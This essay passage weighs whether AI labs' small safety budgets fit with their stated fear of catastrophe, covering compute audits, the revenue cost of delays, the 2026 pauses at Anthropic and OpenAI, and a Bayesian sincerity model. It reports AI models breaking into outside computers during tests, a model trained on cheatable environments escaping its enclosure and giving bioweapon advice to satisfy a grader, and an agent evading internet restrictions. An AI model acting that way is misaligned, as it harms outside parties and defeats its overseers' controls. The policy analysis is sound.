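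That warning is reasonable, and it means a low share of compute can be consistent with a serious safety programme. But it would be a weak excuse in the Superalignment case, where the researchers themselves said they lacked chips. Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 1–2% also aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's figure covers all safety work as a share of research compute, while OpenAI's covers a single team as a share of all compute.

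Neither percentage shows whether a lab gives its safety researchers all the compute they can use or keeps turning them down. If Anthropic's safety teams used 6% and had no unmet requests, the economic defence would look much stronger than if they used 6% and had months of good experiments waiting. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how much compute safety teams requested, received and used.

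Google DeepMind has described its safety effort in much vaguer terms. According to Mint, it told Olson that it had "an extensive team" working on safety across the company, but outsiders can't work out a share of compute from that. OpenAI told her that its safety teams were large and growing. OpenAI's staff have since put much more time into safety, but that doesn't necessarily mean each researcher has more chips.

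Some of this could become easier to check. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures such as its compute allocation, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more systematic check. Each lab would log its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. An auditor would then check the results.

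Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a lab tried to cheat. That may be enough to verify a slowdown in capability research. But if they mean 6% of a lab's total compute, the error could be as large as the entire safety budget. Their method would also record only the jobs that ran, so an auditor would need the rejected requests as well to detect a case like Superalignment.

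### Researchers outside the labs

University and nonprofit researchers can't ask a frontier lab's managers for a bigger quarterly budget. The university lab mentioned earlier lacked engineers as well as a computing cluster, so chips alone wouldn't have cleared its backlog. One example from several years ago also isn't enough to tell how common the problem is today.

For outsiders who need ordinary chips, the main constraint is money. At $2 an hour, $1 million rents 57 chips for a year. One unfilled grantmaker job can leave $30 million unspent, enough to rent about 1,700. A donor still has to decide who gets the chips, but paying for a known group's computing is much less work than finding a founder and helping start a new organisation.

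Some alignment experiments are also very cheap. Each training run in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures took about half an hour on one chip, or about $1 at this price. All 1,601 attempts would cost roughly $1,600, not counting the agents that designed them or the compute needed to test the results. A university could easily afford that, but it couldn't afford to repeat the most promising methods on a model the size of a lab's best, even if the lab let it. For that step, outside researchers depend on the same managers who decide how much compute the lab's own safety teams get.

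## What else a worried leader could pay for or give up

A leader who turns down a research proposal because it would achieve too little still has the money and still faces the danger. So even if all four premises of the economic reply are true, they explain only why a lab doesn't spend more on alignment research. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and research can't do much to prevent it has even more reason to look for other ways to reduce the risk.

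### Safety without an alignment breakthrough

Better security makes it harder for someone to steal a model and for the model to break out of a test. Monitoring can catch a dangerous action before it does damage, and outside evaluators can find faults that a company's own staff have missed or are reluctant to acknowledge. These measures need skilled people too, but mostly engineers and testers, who are much easier to hire than senior alignment researchers. A lab can also train new alignment researchers, which is slow but directly eases the shortage its defenders cite.

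A lab can also hold back a finished model, or slow down work on the next one. In September 2026 Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release limits misuse by customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that July, because those happened during tests, when the labs' models broke into other organisations' computers.

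Slower development is especially useful if safety work is limited by a shortage of researchers. Suppose the field has 600 technical researchers, their number grows by a fifth each year, and dangerous models are two years away. The researchers can do 1,320 years of work in that time. Delaying the models by a year adds another 864, or 65% more, without anyone having to raise salaries. To do as much in the original two years, the field would need 65% more researchers from the first day. If defenders of low budgets are right that money can't hire that many, the case for delay is stronger.

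Delay would achieve little if researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that this was the problem with calls for a pause in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong if researchers used it to advance alignment. So he can hardly justify a low safety budget in 2026 by saying that models are still too weak to study.

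### What a delay costs

A lab that delays a model for safety gives up the revenue the model would have earned in the meantime. A research budget doesn't include that lost revenue, because it only records spending on things like salaries, chips and grants. It can also leave out the pay of product engineers who spend a few months on security, since that may stay in the product budget.

Forgone revenue can be far larger than anything a lab spends on research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, after growing tenfold in each of the previous three years. If it grew tenfold again at a steady rate, revenue over the next 12 months would total about $55 billion. If growth stopped for one month and then resumed at the same pace, the total would be about $45 billion.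 The pause would cost the company more than $9 billion, roughly 8 to 16 times what its safety compute may cost in a year.

A real delay would usually cost much less than this, because a lab that holds back one model can keep selling its others, some customers will buy later, and revenue isn't profit. But even a tenth of that sum would be about what Anthropic spends on safety compute in a year. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, as assumed earlier, a one-month delay that cost $9 billion would pay for itself by cutting the odds of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points, and one that cost a tenth as much would need to cut them by only 0.09 points.

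Counting forgone revenue could therefore make a lab with a small research budget look much more serious about safety, but outsiders can rarely check what a lab has forgone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing although this sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is left no choice by circumstances.

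To check a particular case, an outsider would need to know when the company had planned to release the model and why it changed the date. A delay caused by poor performance also costs the company revenue, but it isn't evidence of how much its leaders fear a catastrophe.

### Pauses and policy changes in 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave up some speed for safety in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. Anthropic also withdrew a promise that could have required it to give up much more.

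| When | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | No incident; Anthropic cited rivals, ambiguous tests and slow governments |
| April | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and froze changes to its training environments | Its own worries about stronger models and faulty training |
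| July–August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model might be dangerous |
| July–August | Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and some higher-risk training | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| September | Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like an employee's | The attack on Hugging Face, and faster progress in AI |
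| September | OpenAI paused training again and shelved a release | Another breach of its controls, and poor results in internal tests |

The February change did the most damage to the case for Anthropic's sincerity. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such general commitment. The company's main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

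Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so the results didn't persuade governments or rivals to act. Anthropic alone might also be unable to build some of the safeguards it had in mind for later models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the strictest level of protection against theft by foreign states as "currently not possible". A company that promises not to proceed without safeguards it can't build has in effect promised to stop, which gives it a reason to avoid concluding that its models have become dangerous.

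Anthropic still says it will delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also says that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until it can match them. Neither commitment applies if even one close rival is careless. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), four revisions later, kept the appendix with these commitments.

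In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It also promises outside reviews of those reports in some circumstances. These measures take staff time and may lead to better safeguards, but they don't require Anthropic to give up a month of sales.

The April measures count in Anthropic's favour, partly because they came before the July disclosures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the transfer of 150 product engineers alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the transfer to early April. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product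 teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

More engineers moved than Glass.ai estimated were on Anthropic's full-time safety staff (119). If each engineer cost $500,000 a year, three months of their time came to only about $19 million, so the features that customers didn't get were probably the bigger sacrifice. But this work also protected Anthropic's trade secrets and made its products more reliable, so a company with no fear of catastrophe might have done much of it anyway.

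The freeze on training environments had more to do with alignment. These environments are practice tasks on which a model learns through trial and reward, and some rewarded cheating. Anthropic was creating them faster than it could check them. For about a month it allowed no changes to the ones in use while staff rebuilt the checking system, and it flagged more than 10% as faulty. The work needed time and engineering much more than new ideas.

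Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that the company knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its enclosure and attacked other systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic ran the simulated cyberattack tests on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. The experiment can't show how much the freeze helped, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the faulty tasks. But it suggests that fixing them reduces a real danger, and that a lab can improve alignment somewhat by accepting a month's delay.

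The July incidents happened despite this work because Anthropic hadn't applied the same care to tests run by outside firms. It then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted most of this training.

OpenAI's pauses were at least as disruptive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company at first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. For two weeks, it also paused trial-and-reward training on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

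The attack on Hugging Face was the main trigger. Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its safety policy, so it wasn't reacting only to past harm.

The same is true of its decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's second training pause, by contrast, followed another breach, in which an agent got past restrictions on its internet access.

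Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that a lab should give itself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than aim for a delay of fixed length. Two weeks might be plenty of time to repair a test environment, but it is only 2–4% of the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment.

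His September essay proposed three steps. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third is for governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

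By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi writes that labs have not given them as much access as employees have, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Amodei also proposed a law that would require outside audits and limit how far AI could take over its own development, and he wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As thezvi points out, Amodei doesn't explain how he would recognise that point.

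### Losing the lead to a less careful rival

Lab leaders can answer that slowing down alone would do harm, because it would let someone less careful take the lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they can't safely slow the race by themselves, and who want governments, rivals or other institutions to restrain everyone. This defence is separate from the talent argument, because a leader could accept that delay would greatly improve safety and still refuse to slow down first.

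Whether refusing to slow down is reasonable depends on how careful the rivals are and how likely they are to take the lead. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the leading lab keeps racing, 6% if it slows down for a year and stays ahead, and 20% if it slows down and a careless rival takes the lead. Slowing down then reduces the danger as long as the chance of losing the lead is below about 29%. If the rival is as careful as the first lab, so that the chance of catastrophe under its leadership is also 10%, slowing down can't increase the danger.

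Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. If so, the company most likely to take Anthropic's place if it slowed down is OpenAI, which has published a safety policy and paused its training in August. Anthropic's leaders may well think OpenAI is less careful, but if OpenAI's leaders think the same about Anthropic, both companies have an excuse to race.

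China is the harder problem for anyone who wants a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But thezvi says Amodei also accepts that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. Both estimates are uncertain, but on Amodei's view, fear of China isn't a reason to reject every delay.

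Fear for the company's survival is different from concern about safety. Amodei has said that his company must keep competing or go out of business, and in February he said he was trying to sustain its tenfold yearly growth, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Bankruptcy would be terrible for shareholders, but it would make the world less safe only if the remaining frontier companies were worse. An executive who mainly fears losing customers could also argue that rivals are worse, so outsiders can't tell from that argument alone whether an executive is motivated by safety or business.

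The competition defence also applies only to measures that slow a lab down a lot. Training new researchers and giving evaluators a desk and a login barely slow it down. Monitoring takes some compute, but OpenAI adopted it on a large scale while competing at the frontier.

A company that goes first doesn't always fall behind, either. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its 2023 policy, and Altman's promise about evaluators came soon after Amodei's. But these measures are fairly easy to copy, so their spread is weak evidence that a rival would match a long pause.

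If the obstacle is that everyone has to slow down together, a worried leader should be working to make that possible. Some leaders have done this. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI if that becomes necessary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. After Amodei's September essay, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing condemned the proposal, so leaders have some reason to say that coordination is difficult.

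A company also gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, particularly if it is in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. If every company had slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would have kept its lead. Amodei may well have been sincere, but his call for a slowdown is weaker evidence of that than a sacrifice by Anthropic would be if it didn't wait for its rivals.

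### An invented example with probabilities

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these pieces of evidence. An observer starts with some belief that a leader is sincere, meaning here that the leader believes the stated odds and wants to spare the whole world, and not only the company, from disaster. The observer then asks how likely the leader's conduct would be if that were true and if it were false:

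`P(sincere | conduct) = P(S) × P(C | S) / [P(S) × P(C | S) + P(I) × P(C | I)]`

S means the leader is sincere, I means the leader is insincere, and C is the leader's conduct. The probabilities that follow are invented, and nobody has measured them for any real leader. At first, the observer thinks there is a 50% chance the leader is sincere.

| What the observer sees | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
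|---|---|---|---|
| A low research budget, before hearing the talent argument | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |
| A low research budget, after accepting the talent argument | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| The same, and little effort by other means | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 14% |
| The same budget, but a lot of effort by other means | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 73% |

The talent argument helps the leader a good deal, but it can't make a low budget strong evidence of sincerity. Even if every sincere leader had a low budget, the observer's belief that this leader is sincere would rise only to 53%, because 90% of insincere leaders would have one too. The leader's other actions matter more in this example, moving that belief from 40% down to 14% or up to 73%.

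Multiplying the probabilities treats the two kinds of conduct as independent, which they probably aren't. A leader under heavy pressure from rivals might spend less on safety research and also delay less, while sincerely fearing the worst. If an observer who accepts the competition defence raises the chance that a sincere leader with a low budget would do little else from 0.2 to 0.5, the observer's belief that the leader is sincere would fall to 29% instead of 14%.

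The timing of a safety measure also affects how much an observer can learn from it. After its models have attacked another company, a lab faces lawsuits and regulators, so an insincere leader may pause too. If a sincere leader with a low research budget would pause with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.7, an observer who sees the pause should raise the estimated chance that the leader is sincere only from 40% to 46%. For a costly measure taken before any incident, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.2, because even many sincere leaders wouldn't have acted so early. Seeing that measure would raise the estimate from 40% to 63%.
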